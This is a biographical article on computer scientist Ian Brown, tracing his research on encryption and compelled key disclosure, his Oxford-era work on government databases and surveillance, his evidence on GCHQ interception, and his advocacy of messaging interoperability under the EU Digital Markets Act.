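# Ian Brown: from the Oxford Internet Institute to technology regulation consultancy

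## Computer science training and early work on encryption, to 2007

Ian Brown is a British computer scientist who specialises in information security, privacy and internet regulation. He was Professor of Information Security and Privacy at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford, then worked as a government scientist, and now advises on internet regulation as an independent consultant. He wrote *Regulating Code* (2013) with Christopher Marsden. *Ian Brown*, a profile by CyberBRICS, a research project where he was a visiting professor, lists the book first among his publications.

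### A doctorate at University College London

Brown received his doctorate from University College London (UCL) in 2001. The computer science bibliography dblp lists his thesis as *End-to-end security in active networks*. In an active network, machines along the route process data as it passes, whereas an ordinary network only forwards it.

This mattered in practice at UCL, where a project from October 1997 to October 2000 tried to make videoconferencing work over wireless links, which were slow and prone to errors. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Pilot Interactive Mobile Multimedia System (PIMMS)* describes the project. The engineers put a gateway between the fixed network and the mobile user, which dropped frames and degraded images so that less data had to cross the wireless link. But wireless links are also easy to intercept, so users want encryption, and a gateway cannot reduce the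 size of images it cannot read. Handling encrypted data in active networks became a major focus of the project, and Brown kept his thesis in the project's directory on UCL's web server.

If the gateway gets the key, the video arrives in good condition, but whoever runs the gateway can watch it. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the service that carries the message cannot read it. End-to-end encryption for e-mail usually uses a pair of keys. The recipient publishes a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret the private key needed to decrypt it. The mail provider can still see who wrote to whom, and when.

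End-to-end encryption is a privacy-enhancing technology, a technical design that limits how much personal data others can collect, read or link. Encryption limits who can read data, while an anonymous remailer limits linking by passing messages on without revealing the sender. A system can also limit collection by never storing certain data.

One of Brown's first papers, *Proxy approach to e-mail security* (Brown and Snow, 1999), addressed the difficulty of using encryption tools. It placed a small program between the user's mail software and the mail server. The program signed and encrypted outgoing mail whenever it could, and decrypted and checked incoming mail, so people could secure their e-mail without upgrading their standard mail software or learning a complicated new interface. *Watercasting* (Brown, Perkins and Crowcroft, 1999) dealt with watermarking media streams sent to many recipients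 at once.

### Security against compelled disclosure

In December 2000, Brown and Ben Laurie, a programmer at the firm A.L. Digital, presented a paper in New Orleans about attackers who put pressure on the person with the key. Cryptographers usually consider outsiders who have to break the cipher. *Security against compelled disclosure* (Brown and Laurie, 2000) names several attackers who might apply such pressure: courts, which may order either party in a civil or criminal case to turn over data; government agencies with a duty to protect "national economic security"; and organised criminals, who go after information as they would any other valuable asset. The paper draws on actual and potential abuses in the United States and Britain. It is written for companies worried about economic espionage, misuse of the rules on discovery (the exchange of evidence before a trial) and criminal coercion,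 and offers them "legal enhancements" to ordinary security.

The threat model groups judges with gangsters because the two cases are technically alike. In both, the key-holder gives up the key and the attacker reads everything it unlocks. The work is contentious because a design that keeps data from a blackmailer also keeps it from a court.

Britain had just passed a law creating a lawful version of this threat. Part III of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* (2000) covers encrypted material obtained through a statutory power to seize, inspect or search. Section 49 allows the authorities to serve a notice on a person who they believe has the key. The cryptographers Desmedt, Burmester and Seberry (2001) explain in *Equitability in Retroactive Data Confiscation versus Proactive Key Escrow* that the recipient can normally hand over the readable text, must give up the key only where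 nothing else will do, and never has to surrender more keys than the job requires. Knowingly failing to comply carried up to two years in prison, and tipping someone off about a secret notice carried up to five. According to the Open Rights Group's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000/Part III*, the maximum for refusal is now also five years in cases of national security or child indecency. The same source says the power came into force only in October 2007, so nobody could yet use it when Brown and Laurie were designing protections against it.

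Brown and Laurie wrote an engineering proposal, *Forward Secrecy Extensions for OpenPGP* (Brown, Back and Laurie, 2001), with Adam Back of Zero-Knowledge Systems, a Montreal firm. It was written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. Users of OpenPGP, the open standard for encrypted e-mail, tended to keep one key pair for years, so anyone who obtained the private key could read every message captured in that time. Two computers that are online together can avoid this by negotiating a fresh key for each session and destroying it afterwards, a property that cryptographers call perfect forward secrecy. This is hard to achieve with e-mail because sender and recipient are rarely connected at the same moment. The proposal offered three ways round the problem: short-lived encryption keys, single-message keys, and extra encryption on the links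 between mail servers.

For example, Alice's mail program might publish a short-lived encryption key on 1 March that expires on 8 March. On 3 March Bob uses it to send her a message, and an eavesdropper keeps a copy of the encrypted text. Alice reads the message. On 8 March her program collects and decrypts any mail still on the server, then securely wipes the expired private key. If someone demands the key on 1 April, Alice no longer has it, so she cannot help the eavesdropper read the message even if she is willing or frightened.

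The scheme protects that intercepted copy, and every other message sent under the same key. It protects rather less than a hurried reader might suppose:

- If Alice wants to read the message again in June, she has to keep a copy. The proposal required mail programs to let users store messages under a separate long-term key, and a demand can reach that key. Bob may have a copy as well.
- A demand on 5 March would find the key still in existence. If Alice wiped it after receiving a lawful notice, she would risk prosecution for failing to comply.
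- The wiping has to be thorough, because investigators can often recover data that a computer has merely marked as deleted.
- Alice may remember what the message said. Records may also show that Bob wrote to her.
- None of this helps if someone has already broken into her computer. Brown and his co-authors warned that secure communications are "of limited use between two insecure systems".

One-time keys shorten the period of exposure further. When Alice writes to Bob, she encloses a new public key for a single reply. Bob encrypts his reply with it and then deletes it, and Alice decrypts the reply and wipes the matching private key. Only their first exchange depends on a longer-lived key. The proposal also sets rules for users who are forced to hand over a key. Before the software exports a private key in readable form, it must revoke the matching public key and mark it as compromised, so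 that correspondents stop using it. The user should then surrender the least revealing key that will satisfy the demand, often the session key for one message, and withhold the signature key, which proves identity, unless there is no alternative.

Desmedt and his co-authors also considered changing keys regularly to protect the recipient's old messages, but dismissed the idea in a line as "too impractical". Brown's proposal partly answers this objection by having software generate new keys in the background and fetch and publish them automatically. The proposal never got far enough to show whether ordinary users would have accepted this. In early 2001 Laurie and Brown, in *Forward Secrecy Extentions for OpenPGP*, reminded the IETF's OpenPGP working group that the IETF's steering group had asked it the previous September whether the document belonged on the standards track. Considerable time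 had passed, they wrote, "without much comment or consensus". When Laurie later reopened the subject, Hal Finney, whom the proposal thanks for suggestions, supported the goal in *Re* but doubted that the group should issue "such detailed advice on a relatively narrow aspect of security". The IETF's entry for Brown and Laurie (2001) now lists the draft as expired, with no resulting standard.

In August 2004 a member of a cryptography mailing list asked whether anyone could design a system that would limit the damage from pressure on a code clerk. Brown (2004), in *Re*, pointed to his work with Laurie and said he had developed its threat model into the fourth chapter of his doctoral thesis. He added that the two of them were "still hopeful" about the OpenPGP draft.

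### Campaigning, and the case for the power

Brown was also opposing the same power politically. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Ian Brown* states that since 1998 he has "variously" been a trustee of four organisations: Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance; the Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British think tank on internet policy; the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights in Britain; and the Open Knowledge Foundation, which promotes open data. He also advised Amnesty International, Greenpeace, the Refugee Children's Consortium and Creative Commons UK. The profile does not describe his work as a trustee or give dates for each trusteeship. They cannot all have begun in 1998, since the Open Knowledge Foundation and the Open Rights Group began only in 2004 and 2005 respectively.

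*The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Bill* (Brown and Gladman, 2000), which Brown wrote with Brian Gladman, another security specialist, called the measure "technically inept". The Foundation for Information Policy Research published this campaign paper, dated 27 July 2000, when the bill was at the very end of its passage through Parliament. Brown and Gladman argued that honest people and businesses could receive notices demanding their keys, because the power was not confined to suspects. Careful criminals had many ways to put data out of reach, and a public row over the law would teach them to less careful ones. The power would also harm business by weakening confidence in encrypted data and digital signatures, since public-key cryptography depends on private keys staying private and no owner can promise that once the state can demand them. Brown and Gladman conceded that abuse of the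 powers might be limited and that the law would catch some careless offenders, but they thought the police would most likely have caught those people anyway.

The police had long had the power to seize a suspect's computer. The bill's supporters argued that if criminals saw the danger and began to encrypt their files, officers would seize data they could not read, and the old power would be of little use without a new one to go with it. Brown and Gladman replied that this was "based more on fear than on reality", since there was very little evidence of criminals using encryption to any significant extent. That may have been a fair description of the situation in 2000, but it was a weak reason not to legislate, because the supporters were talking about what criminals would do next.

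Desmedt and his colleagues made a better case for the Act, though they stated that they did not endorse it. They compared it with key escrow, which the US government had proposed in the 1990s and under which agencies hold shares of everyone's keys before any investigation begins. An agency that recovers an escrowed key can read messages sent long before the warrant and after it expires, and a regime that seizes the agencies gets everyone's keys. Disclosure on demand starts only once there is an investigation, goes through the person concerned, and can be limited to a single message. They concluded that the British approach "inherently maintains a better level of privacy than key escrow", but noted that it might be unconstitutional in countries that protect people from incriminating themselves. Penney and Gibbs, writing in the *McGill Law Journal*, list several other options for investigators: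 traditional detective work, help from third parties, exploiting flaws in software and guessing the password.

In October 2008, the English Court of Appeal held in *R v S and A* that the privilege against self-incrimination is no ground for withholding a key to material already in the Crown's possession, as the New Law Journal reported in *R v S and another* (2008). According to the judgment, published by The National Archives, two defendants had received notices requiring the passwords to encrypted computer files. The notices set out why national security and the prevention or detection of crime were at stake and let the defendants choose which key to disclose, but both refused.

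The case is a good test of Brown's side of the argument. He and Gladman had predicted that the powers would be "obsolete and ineffective almost as soon as they are introduced", partly because they expected a new version of the Internet Protocol, IPv6, to encrypt traffic everywhere before the end of the decade. That did not happen, and prosecutors were using the power within a year of its coming into force. Short-lived keys would not have helped S and A, because their case concerned stored files, and anyone who wants to open a file again has to keep some means of opening it. Still, the notices led to a criminal charge for refusing to comply and did not give the prosecution the contents of the files.

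Brown also worked on subjects other than encryption keys in these years. In 2000 he published an article with Gladman and Nicholas Bohm on who carries the risk of fraud in electronic commerce. In 2002 he contributed, with Simon Davies and Gus Hosein of Privacy International and Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union, to a conference session on international security cooperation and privacy. In 2005 he published a paper on whom remote voting enfranchises.

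His posts before Oxford have to be pieced together from the affiliations on his papers. An earlier version of the OpenPGP proposal, by Brown, Back and Laurie (2000), lists him at UCL in August 2000. By that December his listed affiliation was a company, Hidden Footprints, with an address on Gower Street, where UCL has its main campus. He was listed at UCL's computer science department in August 2004, and at UCL again in *Framework for Supporting Emergency Telecommunications Service (ETS) in IP Telephony* (Carlberg, Brown and Beard, 2005), an IETF document from November 2005. None of these papers gives his job title. The Science Media Centre, which arranges briefings for journalists, lists him as Senior Research Manager at the Cambridge-MIT Institute in an undated account of an event on location technology. The account is probably from late 2006, since the event clashed with a report on surveillance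 from the Information Commissioner's office. In July 2007 he moved to the Oxford Internet Institute as a research fellow.

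## Research and public advice at Oxford, 2007 to 2016

Brown worked at the Oxford Internet Institute for nine years. He was Research Fellow from July 2007 to December 2008, Senior Research Fellow from May 2009 to May 2014, Associate Professor from May to July 2014, and Professor of Information Security and Privacy from July 2014 to July 2016. These dates come from the institute, which lists no post for January to April 2009, but a report he co-wrote that March already lists him as a senior research fellow.

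He was also Associate Director of Oxford's Cyber Security Centre from 2012, according to a profile by the European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference in Austria. The centre brought together academics from computer science, the Institute and other departments, according to *Academic Centre of Excellence in Cyber Security Research* by the research funder UKRI. He was a principal investigator at a related body, the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, which received £1 million from the British foreign ministry for 2013 to 2015. In 2014/15 he held a fellowship with the Commonwealth Cybercrime Initiative and the UK's National Crime Agency. In 2015 the security committee of the International Federation for Information Processing gave him its Kristian Beckman award for interdisciplinary work on information security and privacy.

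The Institute's list of his consulting clients includes the United Nations, the Council of Europe, the European Commission, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and the US Department of Homeland Security. In Britain he advised the Cabinet Office, the communications regulator Ofcom, the National Audit Office, the BBC and BT. His other corporate clients were JP Morgan, Credit Suisse, Allianz and McAfee. In the same years Brown, a former trustee of campaign groups, also made some of his sharpest criticisms of the British state.

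### Rating the government's databases

In October 2007 the British tax authority lost two discs holding the child benefit database, about 25 million records. The Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust, which funds political campaigns, then asked the Foundation for Information Policy Research to map the personal data that government departments held. Brown, a former director of the foundation, wrote the trust's report, *Database State* (2009), with Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, and four others. The report rates 46 databases, department by department, on a traffic-light scale.

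| Rating | Meaning | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Almost certainly illegal under human rights or data protection law; scrap or substantially redesign | 11 | National DNA Database; National Identity Register; ContactPoint, an index of all children in England |
| Amber | Significant problems and possibly unlawful; review independently | 29 | National Pupil Database; number plate recognition; NHS Summary Care Record |
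| Green | Broadly lawful, with any intrusion on privacy necessary and proportionate | 6 | National Fingerprint Database; TV Licensing database |

The green standard is close to proportionality, the human rights test under which an interference with a right must be necessary and no greater than its aim justifies. The DNA database, for example, held the profiles of about 4 million people. More than half a million of them, including over 39,000 children, had no conviction, caution or pending case. Solving crimes is a legitimate aim, but the police could pursue it with a smaller database, and the European Court of Human Rights had already condemned this one.

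*Database State* recommended that officials scrap or redesign the systems it rated red, keep sensitive data on local systems, and normally collect and share it only with consent. It also recommended that people be able to use most public services anonymously, and to sue over privacy without the risk of paying the other side's costs.

According to Out-Law's *Government slams critical database report as opaque, flawed, inaccurate*, the government complained that the report did not explain how the databases were chosen, how facts were checked or how factors were weighed against one another. It also objected that the report gave no legal arguments for its legal verdicts and mixed up law with policy. Ministers rejected a full review of the databases and called anonymous access impractical, but partly accepted the criticism of how the civil service bought and managed large computer systems.

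The complaint about method was largely fair. *Database State* defined red to include "other major privacy or operational problems", so a database could apparently count as almost certainly illegal because it ran badly. It called the National Childhood Obesity Database "simply unnecessary" but rated it amber, although an unnecessary intrusion on privacy fails the first step of the proportionality test. Some of the red systems, such as a planned store of everyone's phone and e-mail records, did not yet exist, so their legality depended on designs that ministers could still change. These flaws do not undermine the criticism of the DNA database, which a court judgment supported.

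The coalition government that took office in 2010 abolished ContactPoint and the National Identity Register. The report probably did not cause this, since both coalition parties had promised before its publication to scrap many of the systems it rated red.

### When surveillance is disproportionate

Brown made a more general case about policing with Douwe Korff, a lawyer at London Metropolitan University. Brown and Korff (2009), in *Terrorism and the proportionality of internet surveillance*, argued roughly as follows:

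1. The internet has become an ordinary means of communication, and police and intelligence agencies have gained new technical capabilities and legal powers to monitor the people who use it.
2. The agencies have aimed these powers particularly at terrorism suspects, who go online to plan, raise funds, spread propaganda and build a sense of community.
3. Policing has become more pre-emptive. Legislators have made it a crime to "support" or "apologise for" terrorism, so the authorities take an interest in people well before any attack.
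4. Surveillance and profiling on this footing put pressure on privacy and on the right not to suffer discrimination, both of which are central to European law.
5. The measures are disproportionate. That is bad for democracy and the rule of law, and it will also make it harder for police forces in different countries to work together.

The last point is relevant to people who care more about catching terrorists than about privacy, because cooperation suffers when one country's police gather evidence by methods that another country's law forbids.

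The claim that pre-emption leads to disproportion needs the most support. Brown supplied some in 2013, when he explained the base-rate fallacy in evidence to the European Court of Human Rights. When the people sought are very rare, even an accurate test flags mostly the wrong people. If 3,000 people in a population of 60 million were planning violence, a program that identified 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 2,970 plotters and about 600,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in 200 would be correct.

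A defender of pre-emptive policing could argue that a flag merely starts an inquiry, and that officers who wait for proof of a crime may arrive too late. That argument is reasonable if the follow-up check is quick and nobody outside the office hears of it, but poor if a flag means a police visit or a missed flight. Brown added that people can hardly challenge a program that even its operators do not understand.

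Brown and Korff also worked together on a study for the European Commission's justice department of how well data protection law was coping with new technology. Korff led the team, which did the work between October 2008 and August 2009. The final report is *Comparative study on different approaches to new privacy challenges* (Korff and Brown, 2010). Brown wrote the first working paper, on the social and technical changes straining European data protection laws, and Korff wrote the second, on how well national laws dealt with those changes. EU countries had all written the same 1995 directive into their own law, but the results differed enough for Korff to fill a separate chart with them (Korff, *Comparative Chart*). From 2008 to 2010 Brown was also involved in PrivacyOS, a Commission-backed network that brought companies, officials, academics and campaigners together to spread privacy technology.

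### How bad could a cyber attack be?

Brown usually warned that officials underestimated the dangers of surveillance, but he argued that many of them exaggerated cyber security risks. The OECD, which was studying "future global shocks", asked whether a computer failure or attack could do as much damage as a pandemic or the banking crisis that began in 2007. Brown and Peter Sommer, an information systems specialist at the London School of Economics, answered in *Reducing Systemic Cybersecurity Risk* (2011) that very few single events could.

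They set a demanding test. In a pandemic, so many people fall ill at once that hospitals, power stations and police forces run short of staff, and the breakdown spreads across borders. In the banking crisis, many large institutions had made the same mistake, and loss of confidence in one spread to the next. A cyber event would have to set off a cascade of that kind. Sommer and Brown gave two examples that might:

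- A successful attack on one of the technical protocols beneath the internet, such as the Border Gateway Protocol, which determines how traffic passes between internet service providers. A failure there would not stay in one company or country.
- A very large solar flare that physically destroyed satellites, mobile phone masts and switches. Nobody can patch a burnt-out satellite.

One of their two worst cases, then, involves no attacker at all.

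Sommer and Brown thought that viruses, fraud, espionage and floods of junk traffic would mostly do local and short-lived damage, because a long and destructive attack is hard to sustain. Attackers need to research the target carefully and find flaws that defenders do not know about. They also have to hide themselves and their method, and they need a new technique each time defenders analyse and block the last one. Most of the attacks that worried people could reach only computers connected to the internet, though a careless manager or a disloyal employee could still compromise an isolated system. Sommer and Brown saw Stuxnet, a then-recent sabotage program apparently aimed at Iranian nuclear facilities, as evidence both of the kind of attack to expect and of how difficult such attacks were to carry out.

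They also thought a true cyberwar, fought only with computers, was unlikely ever to happen, because the effects of a cyber weapon are hard to predict and may harm the attacker's own allies, and because an aggressor has no reason to use only one class of weapon. But they expected cyber weapons to become ubiquitous alongside conventional ones. Since victims often cannot tell who attacked them, threats of retaliation do little to deter attacks, so they thought governments should concentrate on prevention and quick recovery.

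They blamed loose language for much of the alarm. Official statistics might count both a failed log-in and a sophisticated intrusion as an "attack", which makes the total meaningless. They proposed assessing each threat separately, by its trigger, likelihood, ease, immediate impact, duration and prospects of recovery. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, welcomed the report as "refreshingly careful".

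Sommer and Brown's conclusion applies only to single events. They warned that during an ordinary catastrophe, the networks people rely on to organise relief may become overloaded and crash, making recovery harder. A flood and a network failure in the same week could be far worse than either alone. They therefore advised governments to fund the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents, use public purchasing to demand properly tested software, and train users so that criminals have fewer machines to hijack. They advised against an internet "off" switch because nobody could foresee what it would do. In a talk on the findings, recorded as the Oxford Internet Institute's *G20* (2011), Brown also urged international bodies to share good practice and persuade more countries to join the relevant treaties.

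### *Regulating Code*

Sommer and Brown found that governments relied on private companies for critical systems, in partnerships that were "under-explored and full of tensions". In *Regulating Code*, Brown and Marsden (2013) examine the relationship between state, company and user. They use "code" to mean the internet's technological environment, which shapes what people can do there much as law does. For example, a social network can hold on to its members without a contract if it gives them no way to take their contacts elsewhere.

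Brown and Marsden, a lawyer, examined five hard cases: privacy and data protection, copyright, censorship, social networks, and net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike. They found that legislators and regulators had struggled to keep up, and that users had little say in discussions between governments and businesses. According to Powell (2013), in *Book Review*, their answer was multi-stakeholder co-regulation, organised around what code does rather than around national borders. Under this approach, companies help to write and run the rules under state supervision, and user groups and technical experts also take part.

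Brown and Marsden called the legal side of this "prosumer law", after the idea that people online produce as well as consume. It would use competition to promote public goods such as innovation, public safety and democratic rights. An important part of it is interoperability, which lets computing systems work together, including those of competing firms. If users of a large social network can exchange messages with users of a small one, they can move to the small one without losing touch with their friends, and a regulator has less need to police everything the large one does. Brown later spent much of his career on interoperability.

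Reviewers largely agreed that regulation was failing. Burri (2013), in *Book Review*, wrote that older institutions at every level had often failed to master the internet, and that regulators had yet to make full use of technology as a tool. The remedy is more open to dispute. Powell began from that summer's revelations about American and British surveillance, which had ended any notion that the internet was unregulated and left the question of how it would be regulated. The revelations pose a difficulty for co-regulation because governments and telecoms companies had been cooperating closely in secret, and user groups cannot join an arrangement that they do not know exists. Looking past national borders is also difficult, because the courts and regulators that can fine a company still belong to particular jurisdictions.

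### Evidence on mass surveillance

The revelations came from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. In September 2013 three campaign groups (Big Brother Watch, the Open Rights Group and English PEN) and the German academic Constanze Kurz took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Human Rights. Brown gave a statement in support, dated 27 September. The Institute also lists him, without naming the cases, as an expert witness for the English High Court, the Court of Appeal and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies.

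Brown (2013), in *Witness Statement of Dr Ian Brown*, explained how Tempora probably worked. Under this reported programme, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, tapped the undersea cables that carry internet traffic. If someone in Germany e-mailed a friend in Britain through an American server, the message would cross the Atlantic by cable. Near the shore, an optical splitter could copy the light signal and send the copy to GCHQ, which would store the content for up to three days and the metadata (who wrote to whom, when and from where) for up to thirty. Computers would discard bulky traffic such as film downloads, then search the rest for "selectors" (names, phone numbers, e-mail addresses and keywords). The *Guardian* had reported 40,000 selectors from GCHQ and 31,000 from the NSA. If the sender's address were among them, an analyst might read the message and pass on a report.

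Nearly all of this came from newspaper accounts of the leaked documents, and Brown offered it as an illustration rather than a confirmed description. He gave three reasons for believing the reports: the equipment was commercially available, the cost fitted the agencies' known budgets, and the US government had confirmed some details. The figures are also consistent, since two hundred links at 10 gigabits a second carry about 21 petabytes a day, the total the *Guardian* gave.

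To intercept communications inside Britain, the authorities needed a warrant naming a person or a set of premises. For "external" communications, they needed only a broad warrant, perhaps for a whole cable, and a certificate describing categories such as terrorism or fraud. But messages between two people in Britain often pass through servers abroad. Brown therefore argued that using thousands of selectors could amount to surveillance of particular individuals without a warrant for each of them.

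He declined to say whether the surveillance was proportionate, because that was for the Court to decide. He then listed more than a dozen features he thought relevant, all unfavourable to the government, including the vast scale, the secret rules and the lack of any duty to tell people afterwards. He proposed that judges approve warrants, and that the state notify targets once an investigation ends and publish figures on its requests to internet companies. He also endorsed international principles that would require officials to show a high probability of serious crime and exhaust less invasive methods before seeing protected information.

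Brown was not a neutral expert, because he advised the Open Rights Group, one of the applicants. He told the Court this, and the Oxford Martin School, which housed the capacity centre, noted that he sat on the group's advisory board. This does little to weaken his account of the technology, because others could check it against the same documents, but his list of relevant features is closer to advocacy.

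In 2014 he gave similar evidence to the German parliament's inquiry into surveillance. Brown (2014), in *Written opinion of Prof. Dr. Ian Brown*, said that British law treated any communication that began or ended abroad as external, which covered most of what Germans sent through British cables. Germans could complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, but the agencies did not tell people they had been watched. Up to 2012 the tribunal had upheld 11 of 1,469 complaints.

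The Strasbourg case took almost eight years. In May 2021 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled on it and two related applications in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. The court held unanimously that the bulk interception regime violated the right to privacy, because no independent body authorised the warrants, warrant applications did not set out the categories of selectors, and analysts did not need internal approval before using a selector linked to an individual. The judges also found against the rules for obtaining communications data from service providers, and held that journalists' confidential material had too little protection.

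The European Court of Human Rights did not condemn bulk interception itself. The American Society of International Law explains that states have wide discretion to decide that they need such a system, provided that safeguards apply from start to finish. Brown had called the rules for requesting intercepted material from foreign governments insufficient, but the court found no violation in them, by 12 votes to 5.

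The Court ended up near Brown's position on warrants, selectors and communications data, though not necessarily because of him. To describe how GCHQ handled intercepted traffic, the judges drew on a 2015 report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, an official source on a programme whose existence the government would neither confirm nor deny. According to the committee, GCHQ targeted "a very small percentage" of the channels, and one of its two systems automatically discarded anything that did not match a known target's details. This account is closer to Brown's than its milder tone suggests. The judgment puts the number of channels worldwide at about 100,000, so the 200 or so in Brown's statement would be around 0.2% of them. By the time the Court ruled, Parliament had already replaced the interception rules at issue with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

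## Government, consultancy and the case for interoperability, 2016 to 2026

After leaving Oxford in July 2016, Brown worked for the government he had often criticised, as Principal Scientific Officer at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. By November 2020 he listed that job as a past one. He also became a Senior Fellow at Research ICT Africa, a policy research institute, which recruited him to develop a framework linking cyber security, human rights and development, and to set up assessments of how well sub-Saharan countries could protect their networks. He had worked on similar questions at Oxford's capacity centre.

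By late 2020 he was also a visiting professor at Fundação Getulio Vargas Law School in Rio de Janeiro, through the CyberBRICS project. He still held a visiting post there in early 2025, when he described himself as an independent researcher and consultant on internet regulation. In between, he appeared as an expert witness in several British criminal trials about how French and Dutch investigators had hacked EncroChat, an encrypted messaging system.

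In 2020 the Commonwealth Secretariat published *Cybersecurity for Elections*, a guide that Brown wrote with Lee, Veale and Marsden, his co-author on *Regulating Code*. The subject combined two of his earlier interests, remote voting and the Commonwealth's work on cybercrime. As a consultant, he still lists the digital side of elections as a speciality.

His main cause in these years was interoperability, which he had been studying since 2008.

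### Why a better app is not enough

Brown made the case for interoperability at length in *Interoperability as a Tool for Competition Regulation* (2020). The Open Society Foundations, George Soros's grant-making network, paid for the research. Brown wrote the paper for campaigners and parliamentary groups preparing for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the 2022 EU law that places duties on the largest online platforms. The paper therefore argues for one side, though it relies heavily on official inquiries and quotes academics who disagreed with him.

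Suppose Maria wants to use a small messaging app because it collects little data about her, but her family uses WhatsApp. Her app may be better in every respect, but she cannot reach them on it. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that each new user makes a service more valuable to its existing users. Brown quoted Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, who wrote that persuading ten connected people to switch is more than ten times as hard as persuading one, because nobody wants to go first. Even Google, despite its money and engineers, failed to establish a rival to Facebook.

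E-mail does not have this problem because it is a federated system, in which separately run services connect to one another. The part of an address after the @ sign identifies the recipient's service, so someone with a Gmail account can write to someone whose university runs its own server. Brown wanted large messaging services and social networks to work in a similar way.

Brown distinguished two kinds of interoperability. Vertical interoperability lets people combine products that do different jobs, for example by editing a document in Word on an iPad and storing it in Dropbox. The companies involved often gain from cooperating. Horizontal interoperability lets people interact with users of a directly competing service, and a dominant company has good reason to refuse it. Facebook let outside chat software reach its users from 2010 to 2015, then stopped.

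Competition authorities could already order a dominant company to open up, but only after an investigation that might take seven years. Brown quoted the economist Jean Tirole, who observed that a fine does little for a competitor that "went belly up in between". He therefore favoured an ex ante rule, which a company must meet in advance, over a penalty imposed after harm is proved.

Two academics he cited, the economist Wolfgang Kerber and the competition lawyer Heike Schweitzer, doubted that messaging needed such a rule. Maria can install both apps, as many people do, and reach everyone. Brown replied that a second app means another account, another password and another privacy policy to read. This is a good answer for Maria, who wants to stop using WhatsApp. It is less persuasive for people who only want different features, because a second free app is little trouble for them. Other researchers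 had found that people deliberately use separate apps to keep friends, family and colleagues apart. Brown objected, correctly, that habits formed without interoperability cannot show what people would do with it, but this also means those habits are not evidence of demand for it.

Privacy was a harder problem, because if Maria writes to Jonas from her app, the app's operator learns something about Jonas, who never agreed to its terms. Encryption hides what they write but not the metadata. Brown called for detailed rules under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. He also reported a proposal from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, that companies use such data only to make the connection work. He found a possible gap in the law as well. Messages often reveal someone's health, religion or politics, and the GDPR does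 not let a company process that kind of data merely because it has a legitimate interest in doing so. Parliament might therefore have to write a specific exception.

Brown's example for content moderation was Mastodon, a federated network resembling Twitter that then had over 4 million users. Each server sets its own rules, so users can choose the rules they prefer, and moderators can refuse to connect to servers with looser ones. But when Gab, a site that app stores had banned over hate speech, moved onto Mastodon's software, other servers could cut it off but nobody could shut it down. Brown acknowledged that researchers still needed to find out whether federation encourages hate speech.

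### How the duty became law

The European Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act in December 2020. Its draft required interoperability for ancillary services such as payments, but not for messaging. The European Parliament added messaging and social networks, while the governments in the Council added neither. The March 2022 compromise kept only messaging.

Brown had lobbied for a broader duty. He told Ludovica Formicola, in *Interview with Ian Brown* (2022), that he had tried to persuade members of all three institutions to include one, but this does not show that he influenced the outcome. Marcel Kolaja, then a Czech member of the Parliament, has written that he tabled the messaging amendment in 2021, and a former negotiator told Competition Wave (2026) that such an amendment became a separate article during the talks. Kolaja had already asked for a similar duty in May 2020, six months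 before Brown's paper came out. Brown thought the backing of several government reviews mattered much more than his advocacy.

The DMA applies to gatekeepers, companies that the Commission designates because their platforms are important and entrenched routes between businesses and users. The thresholds include a market value of €75 billion, 45 million users in the EU and 10,000 business users. Under Article 7, a gatekeeper must connect its messaging service to a competitor's on request and free of charge. The European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* lists the deadlines for the two services it has designated, both of which belong to Meta:

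| Function | WhatsApp | Messenger |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and files between two people | 7 March 2024 | 7 September 2024 |
| Group chats | 7 September 2025 | 7 September 2025 |
| Voice and video calls | 7 September 2027 | 7 September 2027 |

The duty allows a small service to ask to connect to WhatsApp, but does not allow WhatsApp to demand a connection to a small service.

### Could encryption survive?

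The simplest way to connect Maria and Jonas would be a converter between the two services that decrypts her message, translates it into WhatsApp's format and encrypts it again. But the converter could then read every message it handled, like the UCL gateway, which needed the key to shrink a video.

The alternative is for both phones to use the same encryption. *Interoperability without sacrificing privacy* (2022), from the developers of the open messaging standard Matrix, describes how WhatsApp could open up its handling of keys as well as its delivery of messages. It would work roughly like this:

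1. The company behind Maria's app asks Meta for access. Meta has to publish its technical and contractual terms, and must meet a reasonable request within three months.
2. When Maria writes to Jonas, her app gets his public key through WhatsApp's interface and encrypts the message on her phone.
3. WhatsApp's servers receive the encrypted message and pass it on.
4. Jonas's phone decrypts it. Neither company can read it on the way, though both may know that Maria wrote to him and when.

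The scheme depends on step 2, because Maria needs to be sure that the key she has is Jonas's. If someone gives her app a false key and tells her it is his, that person can read her message.

Several well-known security specialists attacked the plan in March 2022. Alex Stamos of the Stanford Internet Observatory said that demanding total interoperability without any new risk was like ordering doctors to cure cancer. Pixel Envy's *The Possible Impact of the Digital Markets Act on Messaging Privacy* quotes both him and Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, who worried about security, privacy and how his company would control spam from other services.

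Brown (2022) replied within days in *Key points on DMA interoperability and encryption*. The law required gatekeepers to preserve "the level of security, including end-to-end encryption where applicable", so he thought, while noting that he was not a lawyer, that WhatsApp would not have to introduce any feature that lacked such encryption. To fight spam, WhatsApp could probably require the connecting service to provide metadata, such as the sender's internet address, but only what was strictly necessary. It could also take proportionate measures against services that endangered its users. It could refuse to send disappearing messages to an app that might not delete them, because they were not among the functions it had to share. Signal, whose founder opposed interoperability duties, was too small to be covered and could stay out.

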